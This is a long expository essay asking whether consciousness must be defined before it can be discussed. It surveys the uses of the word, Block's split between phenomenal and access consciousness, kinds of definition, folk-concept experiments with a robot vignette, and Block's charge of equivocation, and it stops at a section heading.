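# Must consciousness be defined before it can be discussed?

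## What is being asked for when someone asks what consciousness means?

The word "consciousness" has several uses in ordinary English. A patient loses consciousness under a general anaesthetic. Someone lying awake is conscious of a noise downstairs. A perception can also be conscious or not. A person who reads a word on a screen perceives it consciously. If the word appears for only a few thousandths of a second and a jumble of letters immediately replaces it, the person may not notice it and yet act a little differently because of it. Psychologists call this kind of perception subliminal.

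Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about what consciousness is, how brains produce it and which animals have it. Many onlookers suspect that the disagreement lasts because nobody has fixed the meaning of the word. *Next frontiers in consciousness research* (2023), an article in the journal *Neuron*, reports that sceptics often object that the field has no clear definition, and responds that the field has settled on "subjective awareness". Whether that phrase would satisfy a sceptic depends on what the sceptic was asking for.

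Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, name the three uses of "conscious" illustrated by the patient, the noise and the subliminal word. Creature consciousness is being awake and responsive, and a creature lacks it when asleep, anaesthetised or in a coma. Transitive consciousness is being aware of something, and is so called because "conscious of" needs a grammatical object. Someone can be conscious of a thing by sensing it or by having a thought that represents it as present, so the person lying awake can be conscious of a burglar she has not yet heard. State consciousness is a property of mental states rather than of the creatures that have them. The perception of the readable word has this property, while the perception of the subliminal word does not.

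A creature can be conscious in one of these ways and not in another. A frog that is awake and watching a fly has creature consciousness and is conscious of the fly, but Rosenthal and Weisberg think it possible that none of a frog's mental states is ever conscious. They also point out that state consciousness is a fairly recent topic. Until the later nineteenth century, writers seldom described mental states as conscious or unconscious, because they assumed that all of them were conscious. Descartes held that nobody can have a thought without being aware of it at that moment. In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano still believed that every mental state is conscious, but he denied that an unconscious one would be a contradiction in terms, which left room to ask what makes a state conscious.

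According to the Open University's free online course *Introducing consciousness*, the word "consciousness" first meant awareness or knowledge, either private or shared, which is why people still speak of class-consciousness. Seventeenth-century philosophers narrowed it to a person's inner awareness of her own perceptions, feelings and thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) holds that none of the word's uses has a special claim to be correct, and treats the variety as an advantage so long as writers make plain which meaning they have in mind. It also cautions that the various uses could turn out to pick out different aspects of one underlying phenomenon.

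### Phenomenal and access consciousness

Most recent work concerns state consciousness, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists at least six meanings of "conscious mental state", including a state that one is aware of being in and a state that appears in the running narrative of a person's mental life. Two other meanings have dominated the debate since the philosopher Ned Block contrasted them in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Block called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and argued that people who mix its senses reason badly about it.

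He uses "phenomenal consciousness" to mean experience itself, or "what it is like" to be in a state, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. One example is the way a headache hurts, as distinct from anything the headache makes a person do or say.

Access consciousness is the availability of information in a mind for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Suppose a driver sees that her fuel gauge is close to empty. She can conclude that she will not reach the coast, tell her passenger and turn off at the next garage. What the gauge shows is access-conscious in her because she can use it in all these ways, whatever it may be like for her to look at the dial. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* quotes and examines Block's exact definition, which requires that a representation of the state's content be "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning and for rational control of action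 and speech. Stoljar stresses the word "poised", which for Block expresses a disposition, so the driver need only be ready to tell her passenger, even if she says nothing.

Block uses blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex, to show why the word "rational" is also needed. Patients report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when an experimenter shows them a vertical line there and insists that they guess whether it is vertical or horizontal, some guess correctly far more often than chance. Information about the line influences their answers, but they cannot reason from it or act on it unprompted. Block cites the psychologist Anthony Marcel's remark that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area, though he thinks the example a little idealised, since these patients probably could not make out the shape of a glass.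 Guessing under pressure is not rational control, so the line is not access-conscious, and by the patient's own account it is not phenomenally conscious either.

Scientists still disagree about how to understand phenomenal and access consciousness. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, argue that they are two conditions any conscious state must meet, so a state that meets only one is unconscious. Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction*, objects that Block meant to leave open whether there can be experience that the rest of the mind cannot access, and that this view settles the question by stipulation. Neither side thinks the two terms mean the same thing.

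### What a person might want from a definition

Picking out a use of the word "consciousness" is different from defining the word in that use, and definitions come in several kinds. Hitchcock's *Definition*, a practical guide to constructing definitions, separates what a person does in defining a word from the form the definition takes. The person may report how people already use the word, stipulate how it will be used in some setting, or recommend a use to everyone else.

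A dictionary definition describes how a word is used, so it can be wrong. It can also be quite incomplete and still be useful. "A large striped member of the cat family" tells a reader who has just met the word "tiger" enough to carry on reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) notes that two dictionaries may give different information about a word and explain it equally well. It also warns that a philosopher who wants a definition of knowledge does not want a better dictionary entry for "know".

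A working definition is a provisional statement of how a word will be used, adopted so that a discussion or study can proceed. Hitchcock gives the example of a working group on cancer prevention that needed one meaning for "fruit" across countries whose food guides use the word differently. It settled on the edible parts of plants that contain the seeds and surrounding pulp, taste sweet or tart, and are usually consumed as breakfast drinks, side dishes, snacks or desserts. A botanist can use the word differently without disagreeing with the group. In so far as a definition lays down a use, it is neither true nor false, though it may be wise or foolish, and it is valuable because it lets people compare different studies. Writers on consciousness also adopt working definitions. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of reasons to doubt that digital computers could be conscious,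 opens by restricting the word to phenomenal consciousness and gives as examples a scraped knee, the sight of colour and the taste of chocolate.

Someone who asks "but what *is* it?" probably wants an analytic or functional definition. An analytic definition breaks a concept into component concepts. Schwitzgebel's example in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* is the definition of a rectangle as a right-angled planar quadrilateral. Anyone who understands "right angle", "plane" and "quadrilateral" can sort shapes without having seen a rectangle, and doubtful cases leave little to argue about. A functional definition picks a thing out by the causal role it normally plays, as when one defines the heart as the organ that pumps blood. Such a definition can cover things of very different construction, and the word "normally" means that a stopped heart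 still counts as a heart.

An operational definition identifies a test or measurement that decides whether a word applies. Hitchcock's example is a test for whether a cantaloupe is ripe. It is ripe if it smells sweet, its seeds flop about when it is shaken, and the stem end gives slightly when pressed. A shopper can use this test in a supermarket, where they can't cut the melon open, and then cut it open at home to see whether the test was right. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who introduced the idea in 1927, held that a concept is simply the set of operations for measuring it. Hitchcock rejects this because a surveyor who works out a length by triangulation and a carpenter who uses a ruler are measuring the same thing. An operational definition therefore gives one way of telling whether a word applies, and there can be others.

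Medicine identifies creature consciousness by observable signs. *A Single Word, Many Perspectives* (Baars, 2025) mentions responses to questions, commands and mild pain, the waking pattern in an electrical recording from the scalp, and the ability to describe oneself and current events. A doctor with an unresponsive patient needs signs like these, and an analysis of the concept would not help.

Another way to explain a word is to point to examples instead of describing anything, which is called an ostensive definition. A parent holds up crayons that differ only in colour and calls one yellow and the next green, and the child works out that the words refer to colours, not crayons. Pointing suits words for things that are easy to tell apart by sight, and it can give a language a name for something it previously had no way to pick out. But the child may apply a word too broadly, as when a child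 who has learned "fish" uses it for a whale.

Definition by example lists cases that a word covers and cases that it does not. Schwitzgebel defines furniture this way, including tables, chairs, desks, lamps and ottomans, and excluding pictures, doors, sinks, toys and vacuum cleaners. Hardly anyone could analyze the concept of furniture, but after reading this list most people would count a dresser as furniture and would not count a ballpoint pen. This works only if one obvious category fits the cases and the listener finds that category obvious too. Hitchcock advises varying the examples, choosing non-examples that a listener might wrongly include, and adding some borderline cases.

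The complaint that nobody has defined consciousness can be true of one kind of definition and false of another. A neurologist may have an excellent test for whether a patient is conscious but no analysis of consciousness, and a philosopher who has carefully specified which of the word's several uses she intends may have no test.

### The argument for defining first

Two people beside a pond disagree about whether frogs are conscious. They go on for an hour, and a friend who has been listening tells them that they should have begun by defining the word. Set out in steps, the friend's reasoning is this:

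1. Speakers attach different things to the word "consciousness". One of the two by the pond means that the frog is awake and responds to what happens around it. The other means that the frog has experiences.

2. So what one speaker asserts and another denies may not conflict. "Frogs are conscious" and "frogs are not conscious" look like contradictories, but if one remark is about wakefulness and the other about experience, both could be true. Philosophers call a dispute that exists only because the parties use a word differently a verbal dispute.

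3. A definition that both speakers accept removes the confusion. It need not report ordinary usage, since a working definition would do, provided that both people now attach the same thing to the word. Either they will discover that they agreed all along, or they will have a real disagreement about frogs.

4. A definition helps only a listener who can understand it. Hitchcock makes this a rule: the defining words must be ones that the people addressed already know, or can have explained to them. He imagines a dictionary that explains the verb "bribe" by means of "bribery" and "bribery" by means of the noun "bribe", so that a reader who knows none of the three has to look up three entries before she understands the first. The two by the pond would be no better off if they agreed to talk about "phenomenal consciousness" and one of them had no idea what that was.

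5. Therefore the definition should come first. People who want to know whether frogs are conscious should settle on a definition that all of them understand, and only then start to argue about frogs.

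## Do people who discuss consciousness mean the same thing by the word?

The friend's reasoning by the pond began from the claim that speakers mean different things by "consciousness". One way to check this is to ask them, as Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, did informally between 2008 and 2018. He published what he remembered in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. He talked mostly to academics he had met in graduate school, in cognitive science, AI, machine learning and mathematics. He never told them that it was an interview. When the conversation at a gathering turned to consciousness, he joined in and tried to draw one person out, usually for one to three hours.

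He opened by asking "Are you conscious?" About three people said no or that they didn't know, and he left them out of his tally. The others said yes, and when he asked how they could tell, they answered that they just could. He then asked them to attend to whatever it was and describe it. If someone offered "awareness" or "experience", he rejected the word as a synonym and asked what parts or subprocesses the thing had, in enough detail to help him write a program that would check whether another mind was conscious. He often had to push two to five times to get such an answer.

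Critch recalls 17 kinds of answer from roughly thirty conversations, none given by more than about three people. Several concerned the mind's view of itself, such as thinking about one's own thoughts or perceiving that one is perceiving. Others concerned the body, such as knowing where one's limbs are, knowing which way is up, or feeling that one's mind sits behind one's eyes. Some people named pleasure and pain, raw feelings like hunger and tiredness, or a complicated emotion experienced as a whole. Some meant being awake, and others being alert. About two meant the felt connection between a word and the thing it stands for, and about three meant a sense that life has a purpose. The rest meant having a coherent experience at a given moment, being unlike anyone else, remembering one's own remembering, or knowing which thoughts were one's own. Critch usually told people afterwards what others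 had said, and more than 80 per cent of them seemed surprised.

His explanation is that people use the word for whatever they find inside themselves and value for its own sake. That would be why they agree that conscious beings matter but disagree about what consciousness is. He calls this sort of agreement a "conflationary alliance". Such an alliance is large because its members treat several ideas as one, and it would break up if they stopped.

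Critch took few notes, suspects that he remembers repeated answers better than unusual ones, and regrets not running a proper study. More seriously, one reader argued that Critch had ruled out "awareness" and "experience", which the reader considered the shortest and most neutral ways of saying what consciousness is. The reader said this left his subjects to guess at the mechanism behind it, and that such guesses shouldn't be expected to agree. Another reader compared the interviews to asking people, before the discovery of atoms, what matter is made of and insisting that they answer in terms of moving parts. The answers would have varied wildly, although everyone had the same thing in mind.

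Critch answered that he believed his subjects had found what they said they had found, because their descriptions were coherent and seemed to match real processes in people's heads. He added that he was assuming consciousness is a process that runs on matter, and that anyone who doubted this should also doubt his conclusion. The first reader accepted the assumption but rejected the inference. A person can think that experience is some process in the brain, pick the wrong process, and still mean experience by "consciousness".

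Two neighbours who hear a noise in the attic are in a similar position. One thinks it is squirrels and the other thinks it is the pipes, so they give different accounts of the same noise. If a plumber proves that it is the pipes, the first neighbour will say that the noise was the pipes all along, not that there was never any noise. But if one person says "bank" with a river in mind and another says it with a mortgage in mind, they are talking about different things, and no discovery about rivers will bear on the mortgage.

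Critch could have tried such a test on the roughly two subjects who identified consciousness with proprioception, the sense of where one's body and limbs are. Suppose he had asked them about a patient who can hear the radio and smell coffee, but who can't feel where her legs and trunk are because of a spinal anaesthetic. If they called her fully conscious, they meant something else by the word, and proprioception was only their theory of it, as squirrels were the neighbour's theory of the noise. If they said she had lost most of her consciousness, they did mean something unusual by the word. Critch reports no questions like this, so we can't tell from his interviews whether people differed in what they meant or only in their theories. Their surprise at other answers doesn't settle this either, because someone who is sure the noise is squirrels will also be surprised to hear that it is the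 pipes.

### Lay people, philosophers and a robot

Experimenters have mostly studied how people apply words to cases rather than asking them for definitions. Many philosophers hold that phenomenal consciousness is obvious to everyone who has it, including people who have never heard the term. If so, lay people should sort mental states much as philosophers do, and in particular should treat seeing red and feeling pain alike, since there is something it is like to do either. The philosophers Sytsma and Machery (2009) tested this prediction in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* on about 600 people, 372 of whom had studied philosophy at least as an undergraduate major.

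Each participant read a short story about either Jimmy, a simple robot with a camera, wheels and grasping arms, or Timmy, an ordinary undergraduate. The agent has to find the red box among boxes of different colours and put it in front of the door. In one version he does it. In the other the red box gives him an electric shock and he doesn't try to move it again. The participant then answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?", or the same question about Timmy, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") through 4 ("not sure") to 7 ("clearly yes"). The average answers were these:

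| | Philosophers | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| The student saw red | 5.90 | 5.98 |
| The student felt pain | 6.44 | 6.15 |
| The robot saw red | 3.48 | 5.15 |
| The robot felt pain | 2.02 | 2.54 |

Philosophers and lay people both thought that the student saw red and felt pain, and that the robot felt no pain. Lay people said that the robot saw red, while philosophers leaned towards saying that it did not. Sytsma and Machery concluded that lay people do not group mental states by whether there is something it is like to be in them.

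They suggested at first that lay people care about whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. In a later experiment, participants were more willing to say that the robot smelled isoamyl acetate than that it smelled banana or vomit, even though isoamyl acetate smells of bananas. This fit their suggestion, since people who don't recognize the name can't tell whether the smell is pleasant. Sytsma has since dropped this explanation. He now thinks that lay people place the red in the box and the pain in the injured part of the body, and don't think of either as a quality of an experience.

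*Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma 2018) discusses the most prominent objection, that "see red" has two meanings. In one sense a camera that sorts boxes by colour sees red, and in another only a creature with experiences does. Lay people may have answered in the first sense and philosophers in the second, in which case the two groups could share the concept and differ only in how they understood the question. The philosophers Fiala, Arico and Nichols tested this by offering other descriptions of the robot, such as that it "detected green" or "located the green box". Only 7 of 25 people then chose "saw green" for the robot, compared with 16 of 28 for the student.

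Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, doubted the figure for the student, since a student who picks out a green box has surely seen green. He repeated the study with more people, and 42 per cent said that the robot saw the colour. Some of the answer options referred to "green" and others to "the green box", so he rewrote them to match, and slightly more than half then agreed that the robot "saw the blue box". This result greatly weakens the objection, though it does not show that lay people are confident about robot vision. Sytsma and a colleague, Ozdemir, later replaced "see" and "feel" with "experience", and lay people still said that the robot experienced red but not pain.

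In *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, Michał Wyrwa (2022) doubts that any of these studies measure the right thing. Seeing red and feeling pain share features other than phenomenal character. Both happen automatically, for example, and both carry information that may matter for survival. To find out whether people notice the phenomenal character, an experimenter would have to test the whole range of states that philosophers count as phenomenal, including emotions, mental images and thoughts, as well as some states that they don't. Wyrwa reviewed 16 papers and found none that did this, and he regards the question as open.

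Peressini's *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2014) concludes that ordinary people do have an idea of the felt qualities of experience, though they take these qualities to be physical. But Peressini first told his participants what an "experiencer" was, and Wyrwa objects that he therefore measured how they used an idea he had just given them.

None of the robot questions contained the word "consciousness", and some answers may reflect opinions about robots more than about seeing. The experiments therefore do not show that lay people mean something else by the word, but they make it risky to assume that a lay listener who hears "experiences, such as seeing red or feeling pain" will immediately see what the two examples are supposed to have in common.

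The word "experience" carries the same risk. Philosophers of mind often treat it as the everyday name for phenomenal consciousness, and Sytsma and the philosopher Eugen Fischer tested this. They drew about 600 uses of "experience" and "experiences" at random, a third from non-academic American English, a third from general academic writing and a third from leading philosophy journals. They each sorted the uses by meaning independently and agreed on the broad category 93 per cent of the time. In non-academic English, people almost always meant knowledge or skill, as when someone works for a couple of years "to get experience", or an event that affects a person, as when a mother calls a water birth a great experience. Only five of roughly 200 non-academic uses referred to something in a mind, and those came from academics or from discussions of philosophy and religion. In articles on the philosophy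 of mind, 19 of 29 uses of "experience" and 37 of 43 uses of "experiences" referred to something in a mind.

This weakens the complaint that Critch banned the plainest words for consciousness, since "experience" hardly ever means consciousness in everyday English. The complaint still has some force, because his subjects offered the word in answer to a question about consciousness, and the question made clear which sense they meant. The philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks the phenomenal sense is part of ordinary English, made a related point about the robot studies. He said that most words in this area have several meanings, so people can have a concept without having a word that expresses only that concept.

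### Languages without the word

Some languages may have no word for consciousness. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued in the 1980s that ancient Greek has no equivalent and that Chinese has none that fits well, and she thought science could do without the notion. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka goes further in *From 'Consciousness' to 'I Think, I Feel, I Know'* (2019), a commentary on Chalmers, where she calls "consciousness" and "experience" untranslatable English words that are products of one culture and its history. She argues that claims about all human beings should use a vocabulary that all of them could share, with phrases like those in her title.

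"Experience" translates badly. The French *expérience* can also mean a scientific experiment, a sense that the English word lost after the eighteenth century. Wierzbicka also holds that no known language has one word for both what a person sees and what a person feels. Chalmers replied that "experience" covers both in his English, since one can experience a concert or disappointment. But a person who says that she experienced a concert may just mean that she was there.

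A language's lack of a word for consciousness doesn't prove that its speakers lack the concept, still less that they lack consciousness. Nobody supposes that headaches were unfelt before seventeenth-century philosophers gave the English word its inward meaning. Speakers can also express the concept with a phrase, as Nagel did with "what it is like". That some languages have no such word is stronger evidence against the idea that phenomenal consciousness is so obvious that every people would have named it. The lack of a Greek word is no sign that two people arguing in English mean different things by "consciousness", though it would matter if one of them were working from a translation.

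### Do specialists agree?

Critch had not looked for people who study consciousness for a living. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, replied to the post in *Consciousness is a great mystery. Its definition isn't* (2023), an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. He had heard the same mixture of answers at his public talks, mostly from people with a background in computing, mathematics or technology. But he claims that there is hardly any confusion about the word among researchers, and that nearly all of them mean what Nagel meant when he wrote that an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism.

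To show this, Hoel lists several definitions. For the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness is everything we experience, and what leaves us each night when we fall into dreamless sleep. The neuroscientist Anil Seth says it is any kind of experience at all, and then uses Nagel's phrase. Christof Koch, also a neuroscientist, lists a tune stuck in one's head, the sweetness of chocolate mousse and the pain of a toothache. The psychologist Bernard Baars also mentions a toothache, along with the reader's mental image of yesterday's breakfast. Hoel adds William James, one of the founders of psychology, who wrote that everyone will affirm that consciousness of some sort goes on within them.

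Hoel chose the quotations himself, but they overlap a good deal. Tononi describes consciousness as what goes missing in dreamless sleep. He means experience rather than being awake (creature consciousness), because a dreamer is not awake but still has experiences.

Hoel admits that this is an appeal to authority, and he adds some evidence from what researchers do. In 2023 Koch conceded a bet he had made with Chalmers 25 years earlier, that by then scientists would have found a clear neural correlate of consciousness, meaning the brain activity that goes with it. The two men could not have settled the bet if they had disagreed about what the activity was supposed to go with. Supporters of two rival theories, Tononi's integrated information theory and Baars's global workspace theory, also agreed on joint experiments and on what each theory predicted. The first theory identifies consciousness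 with the way a system integrates information, and the second holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.

Agreement on an experiment is weaker evidence of a shared meaning than it seems, though. Both sides can accept that a volunteer who sees an object is conscious of it, and then use the result as evidence about different things. A supporter of the workspace theory might mean access consciousness, while a supporter of Tononi's theory means phenomenal consciousness.

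Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022) provide a better check in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*. They surveyed 166 researchers who had attended the 2018 or 2019 conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, which Hoel offers as his example of agreement. They remark that researchers broadly agree on what needs explaining, which is subjective experience, but conclude that researchers do not share a definition of it. About 61 per cent of respondents thought that there is phenomenal content beyond what a person has cognitive access to. Thirty-five per cent thought that consciousness requires higher-order states, which are mental states about one's other mental states, and a third thought that there is a sharp boundary between unconscious and conscious processing.

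These figures are less damaging to Hoel than they sound. The survey did not ask anyone to write a definition, because Francken and colleagues expected that many people would find this hard and that the answers would be difficult to analyse. The questions they treat as definitional could just as well be about what consciousness turns out to involve. People who favoured higher-order theories also tended to say that consciousness requires higher-order states, which suggests that they were answering as theorists. A researcher who says there is phenomenal content beyond access and one who denies it must mean the same thing by "phenomenal" to disagree at all.

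The researchers did mostly agree about one famous thought experiment. Mary is a scientist who has learned all the physical facts about colour vision while living in a black-and-white basement. Nearly 90 per cent said that she learns something new when she comes out and sees colours. They may disagree about what she learns, but most evidently found it natural to suppose that someone could know all about how the eye and brain handle red and still discover something on first seeing it.

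We can't infer the number of meanings from the number of theories either. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and they warn that researchers may talk past one another. But many theories can be about the same thing, just as people can have different theories about one noise in the attic. Among specialists, the evidence mostly suggests that people are giving different accounts of one thing, experience. Some of them may still mean access when they say "consciousness", and the survey could not identify them.

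### Two camps

Rafael Harth describes a recurring misunderstanding in online debates about consciousness. In *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness* (2023), which he wrote after going through every LessWrong post on the topic and the comments, he argues that people fall into two camps with different basic intuitions. He illustrates the misunderstanding with an invented exchange, which goes roughly as follows if we call the speakers Ruth and Tom.

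Ruth says consciousness obviously exists. Tom agrees, because the brain clearly does processing that involves several areas at once. Ruth says she means that there are experiences as well as the processing. Tom asks her to define experiences. She says she can't, but that he knows what she means, and he says he doesn't. When she tries calling them non-material, he thinks she is claiming that something breaks the laws of physics, and she denies it. She asks him whether he has experiences. He says he has internal representations and some access to them, and that it is up to her to tell him whether that counts.

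When Ruth speaks of experience, Tom thinks she is either loosely describing information processing or claiming that there is an extra, ghostly ingredient, and she means neither. When Tom speaks of internal representations, Ruth thinks he is pretending not to understand the question, though he believes he has answered it. People who share her view may end up calling people like Tom wilfully obtuse, and being called unscientific in return.

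Harth traces the trouble to what each side thinks needs explaining. If a friend tells you he has a headache, he might be lying so that you leave him alone, so a cautious listener will try to explain only why he said it. Tom's camp applies roughly the same rule to its own headaches. On this view, a full explanation of how a brain comes to produce the words "my head hurts" leaves almost nothing else to explain. Ruth's camp finds this absurd, because she doesn't rely on anybody's report when her own head hurts, and she wants the pain itself explained. Harth's representative of Tom's camp is the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He proposed treating what people say about their experiences like statements in a work of fiction, and leaving scientists to find out what in the real world corresponds to them. Some philosophers go further and hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Harth's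 representative of Ruth's camp is Chalmers, who writes that we are surer of conscious experience than of anything else in the world.

Harth cites Chalmers's informal surveys of a similar division, in which about two thirds of people side with Ruth, but he has no count of his own. His evidence comes from reading arguments on one forum, where people like to argue and have often read the same books. Still, many readers of philosophy will recognise the division between Tom and Ruth.

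It is harder to tell whether Tom and Ruth mean the same thing than it was with the specialists. In everyday cases they agree that someone with a bad headache is conscious of it and that a patient under deep general anaesthesia is conscious of nothing. In this they resemble the neighbours, who hear one noise and disagree about where it comes from. But each neighbour accepts that the other hears the noise, whereas Tom says he can't find what Ruth is talking about. He may have it and describe it differently, or the word may refer, for him, to nothing beyond his representations. If Ruth defines consciousness as what it feels like to have a representation, she will be using the phrase he says he doesn't understand.

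## What goes wrong in an argument when one word carries several meanings?

Ruth and Tom misunderstood each other. A word with several meanings can also mislead someone thinking alone, who may start an argument using one meaning and finish it using another. Ned Block thinks this often happens with "consciousness", and he explains it with a comparison from the history of physics.

In the seventeenth century, a group of experimenters in Florence used one term, roughly "degree of heat", for the two quantities physicists now call temperature and heat. They sometimes measured it by whether an object would melt paraffin, and sometimes by how much ice the object would melt in a given time. The two tests could rank the same two objects in opposite orders.

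A 100 g lump of copper at 90 °C is "hotter" than 1 kg of water at 40 °C if the test is whether each melts paraffin wax, but the water is "hotter" if the test is how much ice each can melt. Paraffin wax melts at around 55 °C, so the copper melts it and the water doesn't. Melting a gram of ice takes about 334 joules. A gram of copper releases about 0.385 joules for each degree it cools, so the lump releases about 3,500 joules in cooling to 0 °C, enough to melt about 10 g of ice. A gram of water releases about 4.2 joules per degree, so the kilogram releases about 168,000 joules, enough to melt about 500 g.

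Someone who uses "hotter" for both higher temperature and more heat has to say that the copper and the water are each hotter than the other, which is an obvious contradiction. The mistake is harder to see in this argument: the copper is hotter than the water, the hotter of two things melts more ice, and so the copper melts more ice. The first premise is true of temperature and the second is true of heat, but no single meaning of "hotter" makes both true, and the conclusion is wrong by a factor of fifty. Logicians call this mistake equivocation.

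Block calls consciousness a mongrel concept, meaning that people treat two or more quite different concepts as one, as the Florentines did with heat and temperature. The word "bank" also has two meanings, but hardly anyone confuses a river bank with a savings bank. Block also compares consciousness to Aristotle's "velocity", which sometimes meant average velocity and sometimes velocity at an instant. He thinks people can easily learn to keep the two velocities apart. With consciousness they keep losing the distinction, because it is hard to imagine having an experience and being unable to think about it or report it.

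### The argument from blindsight

Block's main example is an argument about what consciousness is for, which he finds in several psychologists and philosophers. It begins with the blindsight patients, who can guess correctly about things they say they cannot see:

1. A thirsty patient is not conscious of a glass of water in the blind part of his visual field.
2. His brain has some information about what is there, but he doesn't use it in reasoning or speech, and he doesn't reach for the glass.
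3. So the function of consciousness is to let people use information from their senses in reasoning, speech and action.

If "conscious" means access-conscious throughout, the first step is true and the conclusion holds but is trivial. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action, so the third step means only that people can use information when it is available for use.

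Now suppose the word means phenomenally conscious throughout. The conclusion becomes interesting, since it says that experience itself has a function. The first step may still be true, because the patient says he sees nothing and Block takes his word for it. But the conclusion no longer follows, because the patient lacks access to the information about the glass as well as an experience of it, and the lack of access is enough to explain why he doesn't reach. The argument is persuasive only if we take the word to mean access when we judge whether the conclusion is well supported, and experience when we judge whether it is interesting.

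A driver with a flat battery finds that the headlights don't work and the engine won't turn over. If he concludes that the headlights turn the engine, he has made a similar mistake.

Block allows that the conclusion may be true. Experience may be what makes information available to the rest of the mind, and he calls that a bold hypothesis and "not a fallacy". Alternatively, access may produce experience, something else may produce both, or the two may be the same thing in the brain although we have two concepts of it. People who don't distinguish the senses never compare these possibilities.

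Block also thinks the argument is partly right. A patient with what he calls superblindsight would have trained himself to guess without being told to. It would occur to him that there is a horizontal line in his blind field, much as the solution to a problem can pop into one's head, but he would still say that he doesn't see the line. He would have access without visual experience. Block followed up several reports that sounded like this, and none held up. The lack of confirmed cases suggests that experience and access are closely tied, though it doesn't show which depends on the other.

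The philosopher John Searle drew a similar conclusion from epilepsy. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had described patients who, during a minor seizure, went on mechanically walking, driving or playing the piano. Searle took them to be "totally unconscious". Since they also lacked flexibility and creativity, he concluded that consciousness supplies these. Block asks why anyone should think the patients had no experiences. One of them threaded his way through a crowd, and presumably saw the people he avoided. In Penfield's descriptions the patients have trouble planning and making decisions, which suggests a loss of access.

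Elsewhere Searle discussed a driver who pays little attention to the road, and said the car would crash if the man were totally unconscious of the road. But the epileptic driver was supposed to be totally unconscious, and he got home. The two remarks are consistent if "unconscious" means "without access" in the first and "without experience" in the second, although Searle had denied that the word has an access sense.

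Searle had also defined his term. He meant the states of awareness or sentience that begin when we wake and last until we fall into a dreamless sleep or a coma, or die. Block points out that experience and access normally both begin on waking and end in dreamless sleep, so the definition fits either one. A definition prevents this kind of mistake only if it separates the things the speaker is likely to confuse. Searle's did not, though the friend beside the pond would have been satisfied that he defined his word before he argued.

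An unclear word can also make a claim sound bolder than it is. Daniel Dennett wrote that human consciousness is largely a product of culture, and Block tests this claim under several senses of "consciousness". If the claim is about experience, it implies that people biologically like us might once have eaten and drunk without experiencing it, which Block finds ridiculous. If the claim is about being able to use what one perceives in reasoning and action, it implies that early humans couldn't do so, which he finds no more believable. If the claim is about a sophisticated way of thinking of oneself, such as thinking of oneself as the chairman of a department, then of course that requires a culture, and nobody would have denied it.

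### Does access deserve the name?

Searle and the philosopher Tyler Burge objected that access without experience is not a kind of consciousness. A zombie, as philosophers use the term, is a creature that processes information exactly as a human being does but has no experiences. According to the objection, it would have plenty of access but would not be conscious in any sense of the word.

In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block sympathises with the verdict on zombies but doesn't think it rules out access as a kind of consciousness. A parquet floor is a floor, he says, even though it needs another floor beneath it. Similarly, access could be a kind of consciousness that comes and goes in a creature that also has experiences.

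Block supports this with the way people talk about repressed memories. In one example, a man has been tortured in a room painted cinnabar, an orange-red. He remembers the torture vividly but denies remembering the colour. He shudders in cinnabar rooms and makes excuses to leave without knowing why, and he has bad dreams about cinnabar things. A Freudian would say his memory of the colour is unconscious. But Block points out that the man might still have a vivid image of the colour that he can't acknowledge. The memory counts as unconscious because he can't report it or reason from it, so "unconscious" here means a lack of access.

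Two referees of Block's original article objected to his choice of words for opposite reasons. One thought that "consciousness" should refer to access and that applying the word to experience caused confusion. The other could not see why access should be called consciousness. Block replied that we all tend to use the word both ways, whichever use we say we prefer.

His criticism of the blindsight argument doesn't depend on who is right about this. If we use "consciousness" only for experience and call access "access", the patient still lacks both, and the lack of access still explains why he doesn't reach for the water.

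The philosopher Michael Antony argues in *Sidestepping the semantics of "consciousness"* (2004) that people could confuse experience with access even if "consciousness" had only one meaning. A farmer might blame thunder for splitting his oak when lightning did it. He makes this mistake because the two come together, not because "thunder" is ambiguous. Antony also thinks it far from obvious that "consciousness" is ambiguous between experience and access, partly because it is unclear what ambiguity is, so he argues that Block would have a stronger case if he left ambiguity out of it.

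Block's test for ambiguity is vulnerable to this criticism. He counts a word as ambiguous when it is hard to deny that people equivocate with it, but he admits that this does not analyze ambiguity, since equivocation is defined in terms of ambiguity. The farmer's case shows that people can confuse two things without equivocating on one word.

In *Concepts of consciousness, kinds of consciousness, meanings of 'consciousness'* (2002), Antony complained that researchers use the three expressions in his title interchangeably, and that this causes errors. Rye and wheat are kinds of bread, but "bread" doesn't have a rye meaning and a wheat meaning. Similarly, listing several kinds of consciousness doesn't show that the word has several meanings. A better argument for distinguishing at least two of its uses starts from Manson's observation, in *Why 'consciousness' means what it does*, that a conscious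 person can have unconscious mental states. Being conscious is therefore not enough to make all her mental states conscious, so creature consciousness and state consciousness are different properties.

### Barring the word

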